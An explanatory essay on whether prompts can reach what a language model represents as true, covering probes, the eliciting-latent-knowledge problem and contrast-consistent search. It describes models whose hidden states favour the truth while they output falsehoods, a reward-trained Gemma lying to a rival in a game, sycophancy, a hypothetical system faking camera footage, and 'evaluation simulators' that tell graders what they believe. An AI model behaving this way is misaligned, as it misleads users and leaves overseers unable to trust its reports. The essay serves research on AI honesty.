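# Whether prompts can reach what a language model represents as true

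## How a language model stores information, follows instructions and produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks. They sometimes state falsehoods, and not always because they lack the information. In some experiments, researchers could distinguish the true answer from the false one using numbers the model computed on its way to an answer, even though the model gave the false one. People who add "answer correctly" to a prompt are in effect hoping the instruction will make the model give the true answer in such cases. Whether it can depends on how the model processes the prompt to produce its answer.

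Most of the evidence comes from open models with roughly half a billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights), because outsiders can inspect these models. Few people besides the developers can inspect the strongest commercial systems, so results from small open models are only a rough guide to how those systems work.

### From a question to a word

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the right answer, here "Apple".

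The software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and swaps each token for a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2 and 28 in GPT-J, and every layer adds something to it. The list as it stands at one layer, for one position in the text, is called a hidden state or activation. In symbols:

h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

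Here a is the output of attention, which moves information from one position in the text to another, and m is the output of a small network called the MLP, which processes each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this additive layout as the classical form of the transformer, the design behind today's assistants, and notes that MLPs often retrieve facts.

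A fact such as who owns Beats Music is stored in the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The model computes its hidden states afresh for every text, and everything in the prompt can affect them.

Geva and colleagues found that recall usually happens in three stages. First, the early MLPs add related information to the hidden state at the last token of the subject ("Beats Music"). For the subject "Iron Man", GPT-2's hidden state corresponded to words such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the final position in the sentence. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state. To test this, they blocked the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, which lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the relation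 lowered it by 35% to 45%, mostly in earlier layers. They used only queries that the models answered correctly, so the findings cover successful recall and provide little evidence about how recall fails.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) later found intermediate steps in a commercial model too, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, as they reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could see and manipulate an internal step that stood for "Texas" before the model produced "Austin".

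After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total. A separate rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. When the only possible answers are YES and NO, greedy decoding depends only on the difference between their logits, called the logit margin.

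Because a language model chooses one word at a time, it can produce a falsehood even when it has stored no false information. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the". "Smallest" is a plausible next word because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true endings can follow it. A March 2023 version of GPT-4 continued the sentence by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, though it is the second largest. Sampling can also cause errors because it sometimes picks an unlikely word.

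### What instruction tuning adds

A model trained only to predict the next piece of text is a base model. It may continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore train it further on examples of requests paired with good responses, and often then reward it for the responses people prefer. The result is an instruction-tuned model.

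This second stage seems to build on abilities the model largely has already. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* reports that a base model follows instructions even after training only on responses, without the requests, or only on poetry. Tuning also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow instructions, as *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) points out in a study of small models given instructions that conflict with the usual aim of a familiar task. Tuned models also keep the base model's tendency to continue patterns. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) sets this tendency against instruction following, using conversations written so that the assistant's earlier turns show one behaviour and the user asks for another.

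Post-training appears to leave a model's stored facts where they were. Du, Li and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025). They fed a model a false statement, replaced one hidden state with the corresponding one from a true statement, and recorded whether the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. They repeated this for every layer and position to map where the relevant information is located. For Llama, the maps of the base and instruction-tuned models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements.

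Du and colleagues also computed a "truthfulness direction" by subtracting the average hidden state over false statements from the average over true ones. Tuning barely changed this direction. It did change the equivalent direction for refusing harmful requests, and the base model's refusal direction mostly failed to steer the tuned model. In models of this size, tuning therefore changes some behaviours a great deal but has little effect on how the model judges simple facts.

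A language model processes an instruction such as "answer correctly" as part of the prompt, using the same layers and weights that process the question. The architecture has no separate instruction-following unit that controls a store of facts. When researchers speak of an instruction-following component or a truth component, they mean a function, which may be spread over many parts of the network and share them with other functions.

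It is less settled how much different instructions have in common inside a model. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, tested three tuned models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on nine kinds of request. They found no general signal for "the response obeys the instruction" that matched the best task-specific signals. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, report sparse sets of neurons that matter for carrying out instructions. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports a similar overall organisation across six tasks, with components that only partly overlap. These results are compatible, since specialised neurons can sit inside shared layers. But Rocchetti and Ferrara's nine requests concern things like word counts, tone and format, and none is a request for the truth. A model could therefore handle all nine without having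 learned a link between the word "correctly" and whatever its hidden states hold about the facts.

### Probes and how to score them

Researchers usually find out what hidden states contain by training a small classifier, called a probe, on those states without changing the model. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a separate weight and adds up the results to get a score.

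Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They fed the sentences to two language models of about 7 billion parameters each and recorded the hidden states. For each model, they trained a classifier on five topics to tell true sentences from false ones, then tested it on the sixth. Testing on a new topic matters because a classifier that had only learned which cities go with which countries would be useless on animals. Average accuracy was 71% for one model and 83% for the other. The same method reached only about 54% with BERT, an older language model, so the wording of the sentences is unlikely to have given the answers away.

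Their classifier was a small neural network rather than a linear probe. A flexible enough probe may learn to compute the answer itself instead of detecting it in the model's activations. For this reason, Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and training the same probe on random labels as a control. If it does almost as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence that the model represents the answer.

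Accuracy depends on where one draws the line between "true" and "false", so many studies report the AUC instead. This is the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a probe gives four statements these scores:

| Statement | In fact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | true | 0.9 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | false | 0.7 |
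| Ankara is the capital of Turkey | true | 0.6 |
| Istanbul is the capital of Turkey | false | 0.2 |

There are four ways to pair a true statement with a false one. The Canberra statement scores higher than both false statements, while the Ankara statement scores higher than the Istanbul one but lower than the Sydney one. The true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change the order, so the AUC stays the same. But a classifier that labels a statement true when it scores above 0.5 will now label all four true, and its accuracy will fall from 75% to 50%.

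Something similar happens in real models. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did. The model answered YES every time, but a linear probe on its hidden states ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96.

An AUC of 0.5 is guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. A value near 0 means that the probe ranks almost everything backwards, which takes as much information as ranking it correctly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how easy it is to misread such a score. It uses a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. One version of Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward, lied to the rival on every test. A truth probe trained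 only on ally conversations scored 0.006 on the rival ones, which could make the truth seem missing or hidden. But the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same with an ally, so the probe could have learned either. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the information was still there, though this probe had about twice as many training examples and may have been reading a leftover copy of the bit from the prompt.

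### Information that is present and information that is used

Even a perfect AUC would not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Barez and colleagues explain that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe can succeed by reading another property that correlates with the one of interest.

Some researchers require stronger evidence before saying that a model "encodes" something. *Causal Tongue-Tie (2026)*, a study of yes/no questions about cause and effect, requires that the probe recover the right answer, that its output flip when a minimal change to the question flips the right answer, and that control probes perform at chance. These requirements rule out many false positives, but they still only test what a probe can read.

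Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires changing the hidden state. Researchers can delete the part the probe relies on and see whether the output changes. If it does, the information probably mattered, provided that the deletion removed nothing else. If the output stays the same, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Researchers can also add or subtract a direction in the hidden state. When Du and colleagues did this with the truthfulness direction in the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the model's preference between TRUE and FALSE moved by 62% to 88% of the largest possible shift, depending on the topic. The output therefore responds to that direction, but what the direction represents is less certain. It was taken from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to print TRUE or FALSE, so it may partly represent the coming word rather than a judgement of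 the statement.

Information may be present in a model's hidden states even if a probe fails to find it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures (2026)* cites an experiment on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Adding a vector to the hidden states steered the output in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model where three decoding methods had all failed to find the answer.

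### Accuracy and honesty

When a model answers a question, four things can differ: what is true, what the model represents as true, what it predicts people would say, and what it outputs. The capital of Australia is Canberra, though plenty of people would say Sydney. Asked for the capital, a model could be in any of these situations:

| Represents as true | Predicts people would say | Outputs | Accurate? | Honest? |
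|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Sydney | Canberra | yes | yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | no | yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | no | no |
| Sydney | Canberra | Canberra | yes | no |
| Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | no | no |

Factual accuracy is agreement between a model's output and the world. Honesty here means agreement between the output and what the model internally represents as true, and it doesn't imply intention. If a model represents Canberra as Australia's capital but outputs Melbourne, the answer is not honest, whether the model was following an instruction to answer wrongly or sampling happened to pick the wrong word. An answer could also be accurate without being honest, if a model whose own information is wrong repeats what it predicts a geography teacher would write.

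The table includes a column for what people would say because a base model learns to predict what people write. There is also some evidence that models use different parts to handle opinions and answers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models (2026)* finds one set of attention heads (the units that make up attention) in Llama-3.1-8B that retrieves the answer and another that carries an opinion the user has stated. Instruction tuning barely changed the first set and strengthened the second. One user's opinion differs from what people in general say, but both can make a model's output depart from the facts. They can also mislead a probe. The truth and the popular answer are the same for most simple questions, so a probe trained on such questions might be tracking either one, and only cases like Canberra, where they differ, can show which.

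What a model "represents as true" is the hardest of the four to define. Villuri and colleagues use a working definition: a model knows a verdict to the degree that a linear probe can predict the verdict from its hidden states, and expresses it to the degree that the verdict can be predicted from its answer. This makes honesty measurable, but every doubt about probes also applies to the measurement. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital and answers Sydney. A request to answer correctly could help if the hidden states favour Canberra, but not if they also favour Sydney, because then there is no better answer to recover.

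## The argument that prompts cannot be relied on to reach what a model holds true

The prompt "answer correctly" works only if training has tied those words to whatever in the model separates true answers from false ones. The best-known argument that this link can't be relied on comes from *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The simple version of the argument concerns models trained only to predict text. A deeper version, which Alexander takes from earlier research, also covers models trained to be truthful.

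### The broken mirror

Alexander starts by asking what happens if you break a mirror. A weak language model answers that the mirror is broken, while a stronger one answers that you get seven years of bad luck.

Lin, Hilton and Evans had found this pattern in GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, in *TruthfulQA* (2021). They wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 (350 million parameters) answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest (175 billion) gave the superstition. They suggest that a larger model learns its training text better, including the false things people often write. To check that the form of the questions wasn't to blame, they changed a few words in some of them to make ordinary trivia. For example, GPT-3 wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China,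 but correctly answered that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Larger models did better on these altered questions.

Alexander's argument runs as follows:

1. The stronger model probably doesn't lack the information. If someone asked it directly whether a broken mirror brings bad luck, it might well call this a superstition. (Alexander hadn't tried it.)
2. Training only rewarded the model for predicting how a text continues. Texts about breaking a mirror often continue with seven years of bad luck, so by that standard the answer is a good one.
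3. "Please tell me the truth" adds a few words to the text and leaves the task as it was. The words help only if true statements tended to follow them in the training text.
4. Perhaps true statements didn't. People say "tell me the truth" when they suspect a lie, and courts demand it of witnesses who may have strong reasons to lie.

Suppose 5% of answers in ordinary text are lies, but 20% of answers that follow "tell me the truth" are lies. A perfect predictor of text would then produce lies four times as often when someone asked it for the truth.

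Alexander concludes that no wording can ensure a true answer, but is less sure that asking would fail. Models follow the instruction "tell me in French", and asking for the "truth" might work the same way. The comparison makes asking for the truth seem a little easier than it is, because the words alone show whether a sentence is in French but may not show whether it is true. A model therefore has to link the word "truth" to what it has stored about the world.

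In practice, GPT-3 did not respond to such a request with more falsehoods. Lin and colleagues gave the largest version a prompt instructing a "Professor Smith" to take questions literally, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. True answers rose from 20.4% with the default prompt to 58.1%. (The starting figure is low partly because, when building over half of the question set, they had dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently got right with that prompt.) But the instruction mostly made GPT-3 avoid the question, and "I have no comment" counted as true. Answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, compared with 23.4% with no prompt. These figures also don't show whether GPT-3 held the true answers internally, which Lin and colleagues thought would be hard to establish with the methods of the time.

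The premises about predicting text and lies following the phrase hold only for base models. Once developers tune a model into an assistant, its answers no longer simply follow the statistics of web text. If the training examples pair requests for the truth with true answers, how often witnesses lie matters much less. Lin and colleagues later added multiple-choice results for newer models, including InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human preferences. Among the largest versions of these models, truthfulness rose with size again, though slowly.

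One premise does apply to assistants, namely that a phrase in a prompt works through the associations training has given it. The effect of telling an assistant to "tell the truth" therefore depends on what that phrase becomes associated with when people try to train the model to be truthful.

### Two rules that fit the same answers

Alexander imagines training a model on answers marked right or wrong. Asked what happens if you break a mirror, "seven years of bad luck" is marked wrong and "nothing, that's just superstition" is marked right. From a few such examples, the model might learn to call everything a superstition, even when asked about sticking a fork in an electrical socket. More varied examples would rule this out, but other rules would still fit, and the most troublesome is to give whatever answer the questioner believes. This rule fits the examples as well as telling the truth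 does if the trainer makes no mistakes, and better if the trainer marks even one false answer as right.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, works through this problem for an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. A network called the predictor takes in camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions that lead to footage people would approve of. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, and its developers would like to get that information out. They add a second output, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?",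 and they train it on episodes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's representation and puts the result into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for instance, the translator finds the point that holds the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions alone.

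| Episode | Where the diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | in the vault | "still there" | "still there" |
| A thief carries it out in full view | gone | "gone" | "gone" |
| A thief clumsily tampers with the camera and takes it | gone | "gone" | "gone" |
| The system fakes the footage perfectly and the diamond disappears | gone | "gone" | "still there" |

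People can't label the last episode correctly, so it can't help in training. The reporters give the same answers on the other three, so they have the same training error. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find.

A chat assistant has no separate reporter, but the instruction "answer truthfully" can serve a similar function. Training could link the instruction to the model's own information or to a prediction of what its graders believe. In the second case, if the graders thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, the model would answer "Sydney" when told to answer truthfully, even if it represented Canberra as the capital.

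The direct translator looks simpler, since the predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, while the human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. A training method that favours simple solutions might therefore produce the translator. According to Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay, researchers at the Alignment Research Center doubted that this would always work. If the predictor tracked individual atoms, even a question about a diamond would need a complicated translation. *ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement from the Center, identifies this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. For a language model asked about capital cities, the gap between the two is probably small, because the model learned about cities from human writing.

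Christiano and colleagues also count a training method as a failure if it would fail for even one conceivable predictor, however unlikely that predictor is. They found it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, but they wanted a method that works in every case. The Center offered prizes for ideas, received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000. In April 2022 Xu put the chance of a complete solution at perhaps a third.

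### When correct feedback is enough

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make the problem precise with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs in which arrows show what affects what, with special nodes for an agent's decision and for its reward. Take a model that judges whether a piece of code is correct, while a human engineer grades its judgements. Let Y be the fact of the matter and D the model's answer. Then:

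- D is truthful if D = Y.
- D is honest if it is the value y with the highest P(Y = y | what the model observes), where P is the probability in the model's own picture of the world.
- D earns the reward if it matches the engineer's best guess about Y.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on assistants who are right 99% of the time, and so occasionally makes an honest mistake. If an infallible video review checks every decision and the referee earns a bonus for each correct one, the referee still does best by always giving an honest best guess. Rewarding true answers therefore rewards honesty too, even in an agent that sometimes gets things wrong. If an agent is capable enough and its observations are enough to determine the answer, its honest answers will also be true.

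Feedback with random mistakes can still favour true answers. If the checker marks one answer in ten wrongly at random, a true answer still gets the reward nine times out of ten. Mistakes that the model can learn to predict are worse. If the engineer always overlooks one kind of bug, the model gets the most reward by calling code with that bug correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any agent that gets as much reward as possible in all circumstances will then be an "evaluation simulator", their more general version of the human simulator.

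In the case between these, the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some later, on trickier code. An honest model and an evaluation simulator then both earn full reward in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no preference between equally capable agents may produce the simulator, but they don't give a probability. The proof doesn't cover methods that do have a preference, such as those that reward a model partly for what its hidden states contain, and Friedl and colleagues don't offer such a method. In one respect the proof understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables.

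This problem matters less for everyday factual questions than for hard ones, because graders can look up facts such as Australia's capital. If graders were right about every question the model is ever asked, a model that gave their answers would be as useful as an honest one. The problem arises when nobody can check the answer or when the graders share a misconception.

### What a model needs in order to follow the instruction

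Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, is more optimistic. His first reaction to telling a model "don't hallucinate" (meaning "don't make things up") was that it was silly. Writing as yoavg (2024), in *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?*, he explains why he changed his mind. A model needs two things to follow an instruction:

- An ability. Something inside the model has to correspond to the requested behaviour, in a way that can influence what the model does.
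- Grounding. The model has to associate the words of the instruction with that ability.

As evidence of the ability, Goldberg cites Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and similar work on unanswerable questions. He also presumes that recalling a fact and improvising one use different internal mechanisms. He thinks grounding is then easy to supply, because developers can show the model pairs of responses to prompts that contain "don't hallucinate", one accurate and one invented, and train it to favour the accurate one. Goldberg expected that recent commercial models had been through similar training, but he ran no experiment.

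A commenter on Yoav Goldberg's post objected that a system that only manipulates symbols can't tell which possible world is the real one. But Goldberg's conditions don't require that. They require only that the words in the prompt trigger whatever process separates answers the model has good support for from ones it is making up.

The problem of the two reporters is harder for Goldberg to avoid. Someone has to decide which response in each pair is accurate, and the model could learn to associate "don't hallucinate" with what that person would accept. Goldberg gives a good reason to think that training can attach the instruction to something useful, which is compatible with Christiano and colleagues' reason to doubt that it must be the model's own information. Whether the model relies on its own information or on what graders would accept makes little difference to its responses about facts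 that graders check properly.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to train the grounding using feedback they knew to be flawed. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one-digit addition problems with a user's answer and asked it to judge whether the answer was right. Each prompt also carried a label for how suggestible the evaluator was. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing, where *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and matched the label. After training, they set the label to 0%, lower than any label used in training, to represent an evaluator who can't be swayed. The model then accepted an average of 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without labels and 47.6% after training with shuffled labels.

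The model learned to follow the labels well in six of the nine training runs but not in the other three, a split that the average doesn't show. The task was also easy. Whenever *s* was below 1, correcting the user was already rewarded more than agreeing, so the model only had to extend a pattern it had seen. And anyone can check a one-digit sum. The experiment supports Goldberg's view that training can tie a description in the prompt to more accurate behaviour, but it didn't include questions that the evaluators would get wrong.

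In 2022, Collin Burns suggested a way to prompt a model on questions that are too hard for any person but whose answers the model represents. Burns had just co-written the paper on contrast-consistent search, a way of finding truth-like signals in activations without labelled answers. The prompt would list several of these hard questions with their true answers and then ask another. Burns predicted that the model would answer correctly, either straight away or after slight changes to its training. A good predictor that has seen a run of correct answers should predict that the next one will be correct too.

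This argument turns Alexander's premise around by using a model's habit of continuing a text to get the truth. It applies most directly to base models, which are next-word predictors, and to assistants only as far as they keep that habit. The difficulty of the questions also matters. The default prompt in *TruthfulQA* opened with a few trivia questions and sensible answers, but GPT-3 still repeated misconceptions. Someone who knows who was president in 1955 may well believe that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. But no ordinary writer could have answered Burns's questions, so the model would be less likely to imitate one.

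The difficulty is that someone has to supply answers to questions that no person can answer. Later events could provide some of them, since anyone can check a prediction about next month's news a month later. For questions whose answers never come to light, success would still depend on the model extending the pattern correctly.

### Impossible, not guaranteed or unreliable

The claim that prompts can't reach what a model holds true could mean that they can never do so, that nobody can guarantee they will, or that they often fail in practice. Each interpretation requires different evidence.

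Nothing in a model's design prevents an instruction such as "answer correctly" from making the output depend on the model's internal information about the truth, because the instruction and the question go through the same layers. In Jayabahu's game, calling the listener an ally or a rival was enough to switch Gemma-2-9B's answer between the secret bit and its opposite. That bit came from the prompt rather than the weights, but the game shows that a few words can determine whether the output follows information the model has. A particular model might still get a particular fact wrong under every prompt anyone tries.

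The claim that nobody can guarantee access is much stronger. It rests on four assumptions: developers judge a model only by its answers, the model will be asked questions that the evaluators would get wrong, honesty and simulation fit the training data equally well, and nothing else about the training favours honesty. If all four hold, Alexander is right that no wording can ensure the truth. Developers could try to avoid this problem by examining hidden states during training, or by relying on the model only where people can check the answers. But the lack of a guarantee is weaker evidence against relying on prompts than it sounds. Nobody can guarantee that the instruction "answer in French" will work every time either, and people sensibly use it anyway. The lack of a guarantee matters most where one undetected false answer could do great harm.

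Experiments are needed to establish whether access is unreliable in practice. A good test would start with questions that a model gets wrong even though its hidden states favour the right answer, preferably with evidence that changing those states changes the output. The experimenter would then add a request for accuracy and compare its effect with that of an irrelevant instruction of the same length. Corrected errors, correct answers that the request spoiled, and refusals to answer should be counted separately, because Professor Smith's prompt shows how easily refusals can be mistaken for truthfulness. Some questions should have a popular false answer, so that honesty and simulation produce different outputs. If the request corrected most of the errors and spoiled few correct answers, the pessimistic claim would be wrong for those models and questions. If it did no better than the irrelevant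 instruction, the claim would stand.

There is encouraging evidence from strong models, though of a less direct kind. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on screening patients for kidney disease, playing the hidden-role game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts, which asked for probabilities, decisions or bets. They then inferred a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's apparent degree of belief, which should predict all these responses. For a yes/no decision they assumed

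logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and β is positive,

so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from all the other responses. For the best models, one direct request for a probability recovered over 90% of the inferred *z*'s predictive power above chance. If *z* ranked 90% of pairs correctly and the single request ranked 87%, for example, the share would be (0.87 − 0.5) / (0.90 − 0.5), or about 93%. The share was much lower in weaker models. The strongest model also came closest to acting at the probability threshold the prompt specified, while weaker ones often acted only at a higher probability when the same choice was presented as a bet. That looks like better grounding, and it suggests that experiments on small models may exaggerate how badly prompts work in the strongest ones.

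But Smolin and Wilder inferred these beliefs from the models' responses and didn't compare them with hidden states. A model that always gave the conclusion a typical doctor would reach could be just as consistent across the 16 prompts as one that gave its own best estimate. To tell them apart, researchers would need to examine the model's internals or find patients for whom the model's own estimate differs from the doctor's.

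## What classifiers trained on a model's internal activations find about truth

Probes trained on labelled statements have the same weakness as models trained on graded answers, because people can't label every statement correctly.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It looks for a direction in the hidden states that satisfies a logical property of truth, namely that exactly one of the answers "yes" and "no" to a clear question is correct.

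### Contrast-consistent search

CCS starts from a set of yes/no questions whose answers the researchers needn't know.

1. Write each question out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the hidden state at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and the average of all the "No" states from each "No" state. The two states in a pair differ because the texts end in different words and because only one text is true. Subtracting the averages removes much of the first difference. Otherwise a probe could satisfy the conditions below just by detecting the word "Yes".
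4. Train a linear probe that turns each adjusted state into a probability *p* that the text is true.

Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term measures consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second measures confidence, since one of the two should be close to 0.

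Suppose a hidden state has two numbers instead of thousands. For the cat question, the "Yes" state is (5, 3.2) and the "No" state is (−5, −0.4). Over all the questions, the "Yes" states average (5, 1) and the "No" states average (−5, 1). Subtracting each average from the matching state leaves (0, 2.2) and (0, −1.4), so the first number, which only encoded the last word, becomes 0. A probe that applies the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to the second number gives p(yes) = 0.9 and p(no) = 0.2. The loss for this pair is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. For the final answer, CCS averages the two estimates of the probability of "yes", 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, and gets 0.85.

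Other probes would give other probabilities for the same pair:

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Final probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The confidence term penalises the probe that always outputs 0.5, and the consistency term penalises the one that classifies both versions as false. But the last probe answers the cat question incorrectly and has the same loss as the first. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but it can't identify which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues tested both assignments and reported the more accurate one, so CCS could never score below 50%. They also outline a way to identify the "yes" group without labels, using statements joined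 by "and".

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports tests on six older models, including GPT-J, using ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a film review is positive, identifying an article's topic, choosing the ending of a story and answering questions about a passage. Many of these questions are about a text in the prompt rather than a fact stored in the model's weights. The averages below exclude one model, T0, because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

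| Method | Average accuracy | Typical variation between prompts (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 62.8% | 6.9 points |
| Direct prompting, with the decision threshold set so that each answer comes up half the time | 67.2% | 6.1 points |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 points |
| Probe trained on labelled answers | 83.7% | 2.4 points |

CCS beat the better form of prompting by 4 percentage points. The difference varied a lot between models, from a gain of about 13 points for T5 to a loss of 2 points for RoBERTa.

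Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer falsely by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before each real one. This had little effect on most of the models. The exception was UnifiedQA, whose prompted accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the wrong examples changed that model's output without removing the information CCS was using.

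### How much the accuracy figures prove

Soon after the paper came out, a researcher argued in an online discussion with Collin Burns that matching direct prompting is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. A model that is about to answer "yes" probably encodes that answer in its hidden states. A method that picks this up will do about as well as prompting, even if the model has no separate representation of what is true. The objection has some force because CCS read the last layer by default, just before the output. If it is right, only the gain over prompting would be evidence that CCS found more than the model's upcoming answer.

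The gain is also hard to judge. CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the better form of prompting and the labelled probe, but some of that gap may exist because labels taught the probe what the task was. For example, whether a lukewarm film review counts as positive depends on the cutoff the dataset's creators chose, which a labelled probe can learn. The probe's 83.7% accuracy may therefore overstate how much the models already represented, and CCS may have missed less than the remaining gap implies.

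Burns replied that it was surprising in itself that CCS matched prompting without any labels, but agreed that the paper gave little evidence about how future models would represent answers that people don't know. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 represented roughly what a person would say is true, and nothing more. If so, CCS had found the equivalent of the human simulator.

Azaria and Mitchell, whose classifier did use labels, expected a language model to represent truth because truth helps it predict what comes next. For instance, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" may well go on to call this an old misconception. They reported a much larger gap between the classifier and prompting. On OPT-6.7B, a base model, the classifier averaged 71% accuracy, while asking outright whether a statement was true never got above 52%. Giving worked examples first raised the prompting average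 only to about 54%. The classifier did best on layer 20 of 32 and fell to 64% on the last layer, so it probably wasn't just detecting the model's prediction of the next word.

Some of that gap probably arose because OPT was bad at labelling statements. Newer models do far better when asked directly. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used similar statements, some of them from Azaria and Mitchell's work. Llama-3.1-8B judged 97% of the simple ones correctly, which leaves a probe almost no room to improve on the model's own answers about facts this easy.

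Early classifiers also failed on negated versions of the statements they had learned to classify, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) note in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B suggest how this can happen. They trained a separate probe at each layer on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", and these probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes ranked sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" backwards, with an AUC near 0. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would make this error, because "not" reverses the truth of a sentence without changing that association. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence. A high score on one kind of sentence is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found truth, especially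 in the early layers.

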